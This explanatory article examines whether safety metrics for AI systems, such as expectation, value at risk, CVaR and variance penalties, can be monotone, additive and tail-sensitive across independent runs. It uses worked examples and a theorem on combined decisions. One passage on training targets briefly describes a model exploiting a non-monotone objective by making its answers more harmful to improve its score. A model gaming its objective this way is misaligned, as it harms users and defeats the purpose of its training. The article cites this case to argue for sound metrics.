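# Can a tail-sensitive safety metric be both monotone and additive across independent evaluation runs?

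## What do monotone, additive and tail-sensitive mean for a safety metric?

A safety metric is a rule that turns the uncertain harm of an AI system into one number. Developers and regulators want such numbers to compare systems, set limits and track the risk they have already accepted. Most of the mathematics predates AI and comes from probability theory and from finance, where analysts summarize a portfolio's possible losses in a single number.

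An evaluator may test an AI agent in many separate episodes or watch it in deployment from day to day. A run is one such episode or stretch of deployment. Nobody knows before a run how much harm it will do. At best, the evaluator has a distribution, which gives a probability for each possible amount of harm. The evaluator wants a safety metric that gives one score for each run and one for the whole series. The metric should be monotone, meaning that a run that is worse across the board never gets the better score. It should also be additive, meaning that the scores of independent runs sum to the score of the series. Many evaluators also want it to be tail-sensitive, meaning that it can score a small chance of catastrophe as worse than the same average harm from frequent mishaps.

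### Runs, losses and totals

The loss of a run is a number that measures its harm, where higher is worse, and the total loss is the sum over runs. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring deployed AI systems, uses a loss function of this kind. It assigns a non-negative number to every possible outcome and accounts for how severe the harm is, how many people and systems it could reach and how fast it could spread.

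The distribution of the loss depends on the prompts as well as the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score each response for severity (one of their scores is the length of a runaway answer) and estimate the probability that the score reaches a threshold. They treat that probability as a property of the model together with a stated distribution of prompts.

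Adding losses also requires a scale with a unit, which ranking them does not, because a total makes sense only if one loss of 100 is as bad as a hundred losses of 1. The usual unit is money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that money suits some fundamental rights, such as property, but doesn't suit others, such as freedom of expression. They argue that assessors can still rank harms by severity. A ranking is enough to call one run worse than another, but it gives no total, so an additive metric presupposes that someone has chosen a unit.

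Two runs with losses X and Y are independent if learning one loss doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Formally, P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = P(X ≤ x) · P(Y ≤ y) for every x and y. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on catastrophic AI risk, models aggregate loss as the sum of losses drawn independently from one common distribution, one for each adverse event, with the events arriving at random times.

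Now take a run that causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise causes none, and repeat it 1,000 times independently. The loss of 100 might stand for a leaked customer database, and a loss of 0 for an uneventful session. The expectation, meaning the average of the possible losses with their probabilities as weights, is

0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.1 per run,

and therefore 100 for the 1,000 runs. The actual total may look quite different. With probability 0.999^1000, about 37%, no catastrophe happens and the total is 0. With a probability of about 37% there is exactly one, and in the remaining 26% of cases there are two or more.

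The numbers are small, but the pattern is realistic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query produces one a day on average if it answers a million queries a day. They also show how much a short test can miss. When they took only the most likely response from the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the same arithmetic matters legally, since a provider can call harm improbable by counting per interaction while a regulator who counts per year finds it likely. Any metric that scores both a single run and a series of runs needs a rule for how the two scores relate.

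### When is one run worse than another?

Stochastic dominance is the standard definition of "worse across the board" for uncertain losses. A loss X dominates a loss Y if, for every threshold t, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed t. The run with the dominating loss is the worse one.

The definition is easiest to see on a loss's cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the loss is at most t for every threshold t. The curve rises from 0 to 1. The gap between the curve and 1 at t is the probability of a loss above t, so a lower curve is worse.

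Suppose 10% of an agent's runs end in a mishap with a loss of 1, and the rest have no loss. Its curve jumps to 0.9 at a loss of 0 and to 1 at a loss of 1. Then an update raises the loss from 1 to 5 in four of every ten mishaps. The new curve also jumps to 0.9 at a loss of 0, but it rises only to 0.96 at a loss of 1 and reaches 1 at a loss of 5. It lies below the old curve between 1 and 5 and never above it, so the updated agent's loss dominates the old one. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (Fritz, Mu and Tamuz, 2019) describes dominance in terms of shifting probability to the left. Here, moving a probability of 0.04 from a loss of 5 back to a loss of 1 undoes the update.

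The cumulative curves also give the difference between two expectations, which is the area between the curves, counted as negative wherever their order flips (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018, *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*). Here the gap is 0.04 between 1 and 5, so the area is 0.16, which matches the rise in the expectation from 0.1 to 0.26.

Many pairs of runs have no such order. One example is the original mishap run and the catastrophe run, which risks a loss of 100. Below a loss of 1, the catastrophe run has the higher, and so better, curve (0.999 against 0.9). From 1 up to 100, it has the lower curve (0.999 against 1). Because the curves cross, neither loss dominates the other. The areas between the curves on either side of the crossing, 0.099 × 1 and 0.001 × 99, are equal, so both runs have the same expected loss, 0.1.

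A metric M assigns one number to each loss distribution and gives a certain loss of c the value c. Mathematicians call such a rule a statistic. M is monotone if M(X) is at least M(Y) whenever X dominates Y. The updated agent's loss distribution dominates the old one's, so no monotone metric may give the updated agent a better score. Neither the mishap run nor the catastrophe run dominates the other, so a monotone metric may rank them either way, which leaves room for it to be tail-sensitive.

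### Two properties that come apart

A metric is additive if M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y) for all independent losses X and Y, so n independent repetitions of a run score n times as much as one.

Additivity makes a risk budget workable. Banerjee and Raju set separate maximum risks for a system's datasets, hardware and models, add them up, and require the system's risk to stay within the total. They present this split as an approximation. For independent runs, an additive metric makes the sum exact. A team with an allowance of 50 can do 500 runs that score 0.1 each, without recalculating the whole series each time it adds a run.

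The median is monotone but not additive. It is the lowest level that the loss stays at or below with probability at least one half. If X dominates Y, the cumulative curve of X lies on or below that of Y, so it cannot reach one half at a lower level, and the median of X cannot be smaller than that of Y. Additivity fails for the run with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe. Its median loss is 0, so the medians of 1,000 such runs add up to 0. But the total loss over 1,000 runs is 0 only 37% of the time and at most 100 about 74% of the time, so its median is 100.

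The variance, the expected squared distance from the expectation, is additive for independent losses but not monotone. The catastrophe run has a variance of 100² × 0.001 × 0.999, or 9.99. A run that causes a loss of 100 with certainty has a variance of 0, even though its loss is never smaller than the catastrophe run's.

The expectation plus the variance is additive and reacts strongly to rare large losses, but it isn't monotone. It gives a certain loss of c the value c, whereas the variance alone gives every certain loss the value 0. A certain loss of 100 therefore scores 100, while an even chance of losing 100 or nothing scores 50 + 2,500 = 2,550, so halving the probability of the loss makes the score about 25 times worse. Pomatto and colleagues study the same combination for gains, with a minus sign in front of the variance, as a model of investors' preferences.

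The expectation is monotone because the area between two curves cannot be negative when one never rises above the other. It is also additive because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the losses are not independent.

### What the expectation leaves out

Much of the literature on AI risk also calculates expected harm. Banerjee and Raju define AI risk as the expected loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage of a successful attack into expected economic damage per year. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and Gasiola and colleagues call multiplying the two the most straightforward reading of that definition.

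*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a paper from engineering risk analysis, called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar problem with expected risk, which can rate an extremely severe harm as minimal risk if its probability is low enough. For Kaplan and Garrick, risk is the whole curve of probabilities against damage, and no single number can communicate it. That is a fair warning about every metric, but a limit or a budget needs a number, so the practical question is which features of the curve that number should keep.

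A metric is tail-sensitive if it can score one loss higher than another with the same expectation because the first puts more probability on large values. The expectation itself is not tail-sensitive, since it is 0.1 for both the mishap run and the catastrophe run.

The two best-known alternatives come from finance. Value at risk (VaR) is a percentile of the loss. VaR at 95%, for example, is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 95% (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999). Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. In the catastrophe run, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 0.1% with a loss of 100 and another 4.9% with no loss, so CVaR at 95% is (0.001 × 100) / 0.05 = 2.

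The common definition of CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above VaR gives the wrong answer for the catastrophe run. VaR at 95% is 0 there and every loss is at or above 0, so this definition returns 0.1, the plain expectation. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) showed that the competing definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does with rare catastrophes. *Expected Shortfall*, also by Acerbi and Tasche, attributes the problem to the condition "at or above VaR", which may include more than the intended fraction of cases.

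Three runs with the same expectation show how differently these metrics behave:

| Run | Expectation | VaR at 95% | CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of 10 with probability 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Loss of 100 with probability 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

VaR at 95% ranks the frequent mishap as the worst of the three. It would stay at 0 for the catastrophe run even if the loss were a million instead of 100, because losses beyond its threshold don't affect it. CVaR at 95% ranks the rare losses above the mishap, but it gives the runs with losses of 10 and 100 the same score. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing language-model agents with few runs, explains that when the probability of any failure is smaller than the fraction of worst cases CVaR averages, that fraction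 includes every failure, so CVaR is proportional to the mean. For such runs, CVaR at 95% is 20 times the expectation. How tail-sensitive CVaR is therefore depends on how small its fraction is compared with the probability of failure.

Evaluators of language models have begun to use these metrics. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts and used CVaR at 95% as its main measure, arguing that averages hide severe failures. Its results are weaker evidence for this choice than the argument suggests, because ranking the models by average score gives almost the same order as ranking them by CVaR. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close on both measures, change places. A stronger reason for tail-sensitivity is the possibility of losses like the 0.001 chance of 100, which a test of 901 prompts would miss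 about four times in ten.

### The puzzle

A known theorem appears to rule out a metric that is monotone, additive and tail-sensitive. The usual summary of the theorem is that the expectation is essentially the only monotone additive statistic. "Essentially" allows for a constant factor, which is 1 here because a guaranteed loss of c must score c. Taken literally, the summary means that every monotone additive metric gives 1,000 catastrophe runs the same score as 1,000 mishap runs, 100, so an evaluator who wanted to tell them apart would have to give up monotonicity or additivity.

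But the summary omits that the theorem depends on which losses the metric must be able to score. Fritz and colleagues prove it for metrics that must score every loss with a finite expectation, including losses with no upper limit and quite heavy tails. Many other monotone additive metrics exist for bounded losses, which cannot exceed some fixed amount. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) characterises all the monotone additive metrics on bounded losses, including the entropic metrics, which give large losses exponentially more weight. The loss from the run with a 0.001 chance of losing 100 is bounded, and so is the total loss from 1,000 such runs, which cannot exceed 100,000.

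## Do the tail metrics in common use have both properties?

None of the tail metrics in common use is both monotone and additive, although many other metrics are when losses are bounded. Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are monotone but not additive. The expectation plus a multiple of the variance is additive but not monotone, and the expectation plus a multiple of the standard deviation is neither.

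### Value at risk

VaR is monotone for the same reason as the median, which is simply VaR at 50%.

We can test additivity with the 1,000 independent runs that each risk a loss of 100 with probability 0.001. VaR at 95% is 0 for each run, so the scores sum to 0. The total loss is 100 times the number of catastrophes, which very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so e⁻¹/k! closely approximates the probability of exactly k catastrophes.

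| Catastrophes in 1,000 runs | Probability | Probability of at most this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 98.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 100% |

There are at most two catastrophes in 92.0% of cases, which is below 95%, and at most three in 98.1%. The 95% VaR of the total is therefore 300, while the VaRs of the individual runs sum to 0.

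At a higher percentile, the sum of VaRs instead overstates the VaR of the series. A single run has a VaR of 100 at 99.95%, because its probability of no loss is only 99.9%. The 1,000 single-run VaRs therefore sum to 100,000, while the VaR of the total loss is 600. So the sum of VaRs is not a reliable upper or lower limit for the VaR of the series.

VaR can fail to be additive even when losses have smooth distributions, not only when they jump, as in this example, where each run loses either nothing or 100. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes two independent losses, each of which exceeds any level x above −1 with probability 1/(2 + x). VaR at 99% is 98 for each loss, which sums to 196, but the VaR of their total is about 203.2. The VaR of the total exceeds the sum of the two VaRs at every percentile. These losses have such heavy tails that their expectation is infinite.

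### Conditional value at risk

*Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) expresses CVaR at 95% as the average of VaR over all levels from 95% to 100%. Each of those VaRs is monotone, so their average is monotone too.

A single catastrophe run has a CVaR at 95% of 2, so the 1,000 scores sum to 2,000. The CVaR of the total takes a little more work. Its worst 5% of cases consists of the 1.9% with four or more catastrophes and another 3.1% taken from the cases with exactly three. With unrounded probabilities, the two groups contribute

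400 × 0.0153 + 500 × 0.0031 + 600 × 0.0005 + … ≈ 8.03

300 × 0.0310 ≈ 9.30,

and dividing their sum by 0.05 gives about 347. The sum of the scores is almost six times too high.

Unlike the sum of VaRs, however, the sum of CVaRs can never be too low. CVaR is subadditive, which means that the score of a total is at most the sum of the separate scores:

M(X + Y) ≤ M(X) + M(Y) for all losses X and Y, independent or not.

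### Why finance asks for subadditivity

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) made subadditivity a standard requirement. It defines a risk measure as coherent if it has four properties. The first two are that the measure is monotone and subadditive. The other two are that adding a fixed amount to the loss raises the score by that amount, and that multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. CVaR is coherent, while VaR has every property except subadditivity.

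The argument for subadditivity is that a risk score should reflect diversification. A bank that spreads its money over several investments is less likely to lose on all of them at once. Tasche notes that a rule without subadditivity can give a large firm an incentive to split in two, because the two halves might need less capital than the whole.

If a metric scales with the size of the loss, making it additive would remove any credit for diversification. For example, one huge run that loses 100,000 with probability 0.001 has a CVaR at 95% of 2,000, since its loss is 1,000 times that of a single catastrophe run. If CVaR were additive, the 1,000 catastrophe runs would together score 2,000 as well, even though their combined loss almost never reaches 1,000. Their actual CVaR is 347, which is about 1,650 lower because their risk is spread across independent runs rather than concentrated in one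 event.

Subadditivity is also useful in practice because banks often don't know how their losses depend on each other, and additivity as defined here covers only independent losses. With a subadditive metric, the sum of the values for the separate losses is an upper limit on the value for the total loss, however the losses depend on each other. For CVaR, Tasche points out that no smaller upper limit is guaranteed to hold without further information, because the CVaR of the total equals the sum of the separate CVaRs when the losses rise and fall together.

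Banks still want figures for their departments that add up to the figure for the whole firm. Tasche first computes the risk of the total, then gives each part a share equal to the rate at which the total's risk grows as that part is scaled up. These shares add up exactly to the total, but each run's share depends on the other runs. A catastrophe run has a CVaR at 95% of 2 when taken alone. Its share is 0.347 as one of 1,000 identical runs and about 0.107 as one of a million, which is barely above its expected loss of 0.1. An evaluator who doesn't yet know how many runs will follow therefore can't calculate a run's share.

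Not everyone accepts subadditivity as a requirement. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?*, a paper on capital rules for insurers and banks, shows that a merger can reduce the required capital so much that the risk of losses exceeding it rises. The paper proposes an extra condition to prevent this, which VaR satisfies at a suitable level. This objection matters less for safety metrics than for banks, because a subadditive metric fails the additivity test anyway unless the inequality is an equality for all independent losses.

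### Penalties for spread

Another way to make a metric react to rare large losses is to start from the expectation and add a penalty for spread. With the variance as the penalty, the score is

M(X) = E[X] + c · Var(X),

where c is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Insurers know this as the variance principle for setting premiums. It is additive for every c, like the plain sum of expectation and variance. *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* (1974) calls additivity very desirable in theory and in practice, but finds this particular rule unsatisfactory.

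A coin flip shows how the failure of monotonicity depends on c. A certain loss of 10 scores 10. A fair coin flip between a loss of 0 and a loss of 10 has an expectation of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 + 25c. When c exceeds 0.2, the coin flip scores worse than the certain loss, even though it never loses more than 10. At c = 0.3, the value in the 1974 paper, the coin flip scores 12.5.

A smaller c only moves the problem to larger losses. A fair coin flip between 0 and L scores L/2 + cL²/4, which is more than L whenever L is larger than 2/c. For c = 0.01, that happens when L is above 200.

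A cap on losses would help. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and L, and X dominates Y. Then the difference between their scores is

M(X) − M(Y) = (E[X] − E[Y]) · (1 − c(E[X] + E[Y])) + c(E[X²] − E[Y²]).

The last term is nonnegative because X dominates Y and both losses are at least 0. The first term is also nonnegative if c is at most 1/(2L), because the two expectations add up to at most 2L. For runs with losses of at most 100, c = 0.005 meets this condition. With that weight, the catastrophe run scores about 0.15 and a run with a 10% chance of losing 1 scores about 0.1005, although both have an expected loss of 0.1.

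But the metric must also score the whole series, and the total loss over 1,000 runs can reach 100,000. With c = 0.005, a series certain to lose 1,000 scores 1,000, while a series with an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing scores 1,750. To get the same guarantee for totals up to 100,000, the evaluator would have to lower c to 0.000005. The catastrophe run would then score 0.10005, and the metric would have almost no tail-sensitivity left.

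The variance also counts unusually good outcomes as risk. For example, one run might normally cause a loss of 10 but cause a loss of 20 one time in ten, while another normally causes a loss of 12 but only 2 one time in ten. Both have an expectation of 11 and a variance of 9, so they get the same score for every c, even though only the first has a bad tail. The 1974 paper raises the same objection about skewness, which is how lopsided a distribution is towards large or small values.

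Many engineers and investors would use the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, because it has the same unit as the loss. The score is then the expected loss plus a weight λ times the standard deviation. Rockafellar points out that this score can rate one decision as worse than another even if its loss is certain to be lower. A coin flip between losses of 0 and 10 scores 5 + 5λ, which is worse than a certain loss of 10 if λ is above 1. Smaller weights fail when a loss is nearly certain. With λ = 0.1, a loss of 10 with probability 0.995, and 0 otherwise, scores 10.02.

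The standard deviation isn't additive either, since it grows only with the square root of n for a sum of n independent, identically distributed losses. With λ = 1, one catastrophe run scores 0.1 + 3.16 = 3.26. The scores of 1,000 such runs add up to 3,261, but their total loss scores only about 200.

### What AI evaluators need from CVaR

Whether the lack of additivity matters depends on how the evaluator uses the score. AI researchers now often use CVaR to rank and train models and to set limits, and in each case they score one distribution at a time.

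In the SHARP framework, for example, Abhishek and colleagues rank eleven models on a fixed set of 901 prompts. Three language models rate every answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. Each of the four ratings h lies between 0 and 1, and the answer's log-risk is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four. Two ratings of 0.5 add 1.39 to the log-risk, the same as a single rating of 0.75. CVaR at 95% is the average log-risk of the worst answers, roughly 46 of the 901.

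This procedure adds up different kinds of harm within one answer. It doesn't add CVaRs across prompts or models, so the ranking doesn't need an additive metric. The ranking does need a monotone metric, because otherwise a model whose answers are consistently more harmful could rank as safer. The same holds for Abhishek and colleagues' suggestion to exclude every model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen limit.

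For this ranking, CVaR adds little to the average. In Abhishek and colleagues' results, CVaR differs by at most about 13% among models whose average log-risk lies within 10% of each other, although they write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. They give GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that flips, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures, though overlap alone doesn't prove that the models are equally risky.

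The choice of scale can also change the models' order. CVaR of log-risk puts Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly ahead of Qwen3-235B (3.87 against 3.90), but on the original 0 to 1 scale, the same answers put Qwen3-235B slightly ahead (0.967 against 0.971). The logarithm keeps the answers in the same order but stretches the distances between the worst ones, and CVaR depends on those distances because it is an average. This dependence is in tension with the researchers' own description of log-risk as meaningful mainly for ordering.

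Tests of agents also use limits on CVaR. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) runs each policy (a trained rule for choosing actions) for 100 episodes and calls it tail-safe if the average cost of its ten costliest episodes is within the budget. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cheapest way to combine an AI agent with human review in a given workflow, such as auditing patient records. It requires a minimum success rate and allows an optional limit on tail risk, with CVaR as one candidate measure. Monotonicity is enough for both purposes, because it guarantees that a change that lowers the cost of every outcome cannot push a system over the limit.

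These limits apply to a single episode or case. For a month of deployment, subadditivity gives a cautious upper bound. If each of 1,000 runs has a CVaR of at most 2, their total has a CVaR of at most 2,000. The true figure can be far lower, as the running example showed.

A tail metric can also be used as a training objective. Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its answers get a higher average reward from a second model trained on human preferences. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average with CVaR, so that training concentrates on the most toxic or negative answers. It tests the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. The developer has to choose what fraction of answers counts as the worst before training, and changing that fraction requires training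 another model.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, remove that restriction by giving the model the desired fraction as an extra input. Their method relies on a formula for CVaR that avoids sorting the outcomes. In terms of losses, CVaR at 95% is the smallest value of

C + E[max(0, X − C)] / 0.05

over all thresholds C. For the catastrophe run the best threshold is C = 0, which again gives 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. During training, a small neural network learns the threshold for each prompt and each fraction, while the language model learns to avoid answers that fall on the wrong side of it.

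Liu and colleagues trained on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of answers and then tested on fractions in between. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with about 70 million parameters. On a safety benchmark with harmful requests, where higher scores are better, these were the averages over the worst 20% of answers:

| Model | Score on the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 |
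| Fine-tuned on the worst 90% only | 5.57 |
| Fine-tuned on the worst 10% only | 8.48 |
| One model for all fractions | 8.54 |
| Fine-tuned on the worst 20% only | 8.58 |

Training on a narrow tail made a clear difference here and lowered scores only slightly elsewhere. On the worst 80% of answers, which is close to the overall average, the model trained on the worst 10% scored 9.14, while a model trained on the worst 80% scored 9.21. But an automatic harm model produced these scores, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

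CVaR averages the worst fraction of outcomes, and the size of that fraction limits what training on CVaR can do about catastrophes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* explains that CVaR is proportional to the overall average when all failures together are rarer than the fraction. If fewer than 10% of runs fail, training on the worst 10% therefore gives a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe no more weight relative to smaller harms than training on the average would.

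The other difference is that Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas SHARP uses the worst cases among the prompts. Suppose a model always causes a loss of 10 on half of the prompts and none on the other half. The average of the CVaRs is 5, but the CVaR over all answers together is 10 for any worst fraction up to one half. A model that fails reliably on a few prompts therefore looks better under Liu and colleagues' training target than under SHARP.

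Monotonicity matters even more in training than in ranking, because an optimizer will exploit any flaw in its target. If the target is the expected loss plus 0.3 times the variance, a model whose answers cause a loss of 0 or 10 with equal probability could improve its score from 12.5 to 10 by causing a loss of 10 every time. CVaR is monotone, so a model can't improve its score by making its answers more harmful.

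Researchers can also compare models without a single score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares a new model's whole distribution of harm with a reference model's and penalizes the new model where it puts more probability on severe harm. If the reference distribution dominates the new model's, the new model is at least as safe under every monotone metric. The comparison is only relative to the reference, though, and gives no figure that an evaluator could add up over runs.

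The expectation is included here for comparison:

| Metric | Monotone | Additive | Tail-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Yes | Yes | No |
| VaR | Yes | No | Only up to its percentile |
| CVaR | Yes | No, but subadditive | Yes, if the worst fraction is small enough |
| Expectation + λ × standard deviation | No | No | Yes |
| Expectation + c × variance | No | Yes | Yes |

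## What goes wrong when a metric lacks one of the two properties?

If a metric isn't monotone, a team that follows it can pick an option that is outright worse than the alternative. If the metric is monotone but not additive, the team can pick the better-scoring option in each of two separate decisions and still end up with a total loss that is worse across the board than the total from the options it rejected.

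### Two decisions by value at risk

Suppose a team makes two independent decisions about an AI agent and always picks the option with the lower 95% VaR. The first decision is whether to let the agent send emails unchecked (A) or pay for a review that removes the risk (A′). The second is which of two backup systems to use (B or B′).

| Option | Loss | VaR at 95% | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
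| A | 100 with probability 4%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A′ | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 with probability 4%, otherwise 9 | 9 | 12.64 |
| B′ | 10 with probability 6%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.6 |

The team picks A and B. Each has a 4% chance of losing 100, which is too rare to affect VaR at 95%, while the 6% chance of losing 10 under B′ is just frequent enough to affect it.

The total loss from A and B is 9 if neither large loss happens, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. Otherwise the total is 100, 109 or 200, so the team loses at least 100 with probability 7.84%. The rejected options, A′ and B′, would have cost 1 in total with probability 94% and 11 with probability 6%. To check for dominance, we compare how likely each total is to exceed every threshold t (each row includes its lower end but not its upper end):

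| Threshold t | Chosen total (A + B) exceeds t | Rejected total (A′ + B′) exceeds t |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 9 | 100% | 6% |
| 9 to 11 | 7.84% | 6% |
| 11 to 100 | 7.84% | 0% |
| 100 to 109 | 4% | 0% |
| 109 to 200 | 0.16% | 0% |
| 200 and above | 0% | 0% |

The chosen total is at least as likely as the rejected one to exceed any threshold, so it dominates the rejected total. The two probabilities are close only for thresholds between 9 and 11. If A and B each had a 3% chance of the large loss instead of 4%, the chosen total's chance of exceeding a threshold in that range would be 5.91% instead of 7.84%, and neither total would dominate the other. At 4%, every monotone metric scores the chosen total as at least as bad as the rejected one, no matter how much weight the metric puts on the tail. That includes VaR at 95% itself, which is 100 for the chosen total and 11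 for the rejected one.

### Paying more for the same risk

A team using CVaR at 95% would have avoided this mistake. CVaR is 80 for A and 1 for A′, and 81.8 for B and 10 for B′. But CVaR isn't additive either, and it leads to a mistake on a different pair of decisions.

Call a run risky if it causes a loss of 100 with probability 4% and otherwise none, as A does. In one decision, the team can accept a risky run or avoid it at a certain cost of 79. The run has a CVaR of 80, so the team pays the 79. In the other decision, the team can accept two independent risky runs, or one risky run plus a certain cost of 24. The CVaR of two risky runs is

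(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2,

because the worst 5% of cases consists of the 0.16% with two losses and another 4.84% with one. The alternative scores 80 + 24 = 104, so the team accepts the two runs.

The team now faces two risky runs and a certain cost of 79. The options it rejected also add up to two risky runs, with exactly the same risk but a certain cost of only 24, which is 55 less.

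A metric that is additive but not monotone causes a different problem, and looking at the total doesn't reveal it. With the expectation plus 0.3 times the variance, the coin flip between losses of 0 and 10 scores 12.5, so a team using this metric would accept a certain loss of 12 to avoid it. Over 1,000 independent flips, the score is 12,500, against 12,000 for the certain losses. The certain losses still score better, even though the total loss from the flips can't exceed 10,000.

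### The combined-choices theorem

These examples are instances of a general theorem about two decision makers who face independent decisions and don't coordinate. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) prove it in *Supplement to "Monotone Additive Statistics"*, and it is Theorem 5 in the published paper. They state it for gambles with gains and losses, and reversing the signs gives the version for losses used here.

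The theorem assumes that every option is a bounded gamble, so no loss can exceed some fixed amount. Each decision maker has a rule that can compare any two options and never ranks them in a circle. The rule must also meet two conditions:

- **Continuity:** if the rule strictly favours X over Y, it still does so when X carries a small enough extra cost.
- **Responsiveness:** any certain extra cost, however small, makes an option less attractive.

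Under these assumptions, the total loss from the chosen options never strictly dominates the total from the rejected ones if and only if both decision makers rank options by the same monotone additive metric. Strict dominance excludes the case where the two totals have the same distribution. VaR and CVaR satisfy continuity and responsiveness, since adding a fixed loss raises both by exactly that amount, but they are not additive. The theorem allows metrics other than the expectation, because on bounded losses there are many monotone additive metrics, all of them weighted averages of entropic metrics.

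One direction of the proof is short. Suppose both decision makers use the metric M, one picks X over X′ and the other picks Y over Y′. Then M(X) < M(X′) and M(Y) < M(Y′), so M(X + Y) < M(X′ + Y′) by additivity. If X + Y dominated X′ + Y′, monotonicity would require M(X + Y) ≥ M(X′ + Y′), which is a contradiction.

The proof of the other direction first shows that the two decision makers must use the same rule, even if each already has a monotone additive metric. Suppose one team uses expected loss and another uses the largest possible loss, which are both monotone and additive. The first team would accept a catastrophe run, whose expected loss is 0.1, plus a certain loss of 0.5 rather than a certain loss of 1. The second team, offered a choice between an independent run of the same kind and a certain loss of 1, would accept the certain loss. Together they bear one catastrophe run and a certain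 loss of 1.5. If each team had chosen its other option, they would have borne one catastrophe run and a certain loss of 1.

Next, Mu and colleagues use continuity and responsiveness to assign each option the certain loss that the rule ranks as equally bad. This loss is the metric, and they still have to show that it is additive and monotone.

Suppose a non-additive metric scores X and Y as equally bad, but adding an independent loss Z to both makes one total score worse than the other. Someone can then construct a pair of decisions that leads to a dominating total loss, as in the CVaR example. A risky run and a certain loss of 80 have the same CVaR, but after adding another risky run to each, the scores are 103.2 and 160. The team could waste 55 because that is less than the 56.8 gap between the scores.

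Monotonicity follows from pairing a decision with a trivial one, such as whether to accept a tiny certain loss. If the rule chose a dominating loss in the first decision, the combined loss would also dominate its alternative.

Both technical conditions matter. Without responsiveness, a rule that treats all options as equally good would pass, because it never strictly favours anything. Without continuity, a rule that compares expected losses and uses the largest possible loss only to break ties would also pass. A total that strictly dominates another has a higher expectation, so this rule never leads to choosing the worse total. It would rank the mishap run above the catastrophe run, which has the same expected loss. But it would never favour an option with even slightly higher expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, and no single score can represent it.

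### When people decide one question at a time

Economists studied the same problem in human decisions before the theorem. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) describe a narrow bracketer as someone who applies the same preferences to each decision separately, and a broad bracketer as someone who applies them to all possible combinations of choices.

Suppose someone finds a risk as bad as a sure loss of 30, but finds the same risk plus a sure loss of 50 only as bad as a sure loss of 70. In one decision, they would pay 29 to avoid the risk, and in another, they would keep the risk and the loss of 50 rather than accept a sure loss of 71. In total they bear the risk and a loss of 79, although the options they turned down add up to the same risk and a loss of 71. Rabin and Weizsäcker's main theoretical result is that such a pair of independent decisions exists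 whenever adding a sure amount to every outcome of a gamble changes how much someone would pay, relative to the expectation, to avoid it.

Among people who maximize expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion avoid this problem, because their aversion to a given risk doesn't depend on how much money they already have. But VaR and CVaR also pass this test, because a guaranteed extra loss adds its own amount to the score. Showing that they still fail requires the combined-choices theorem, which covers added losses that are uncertain.

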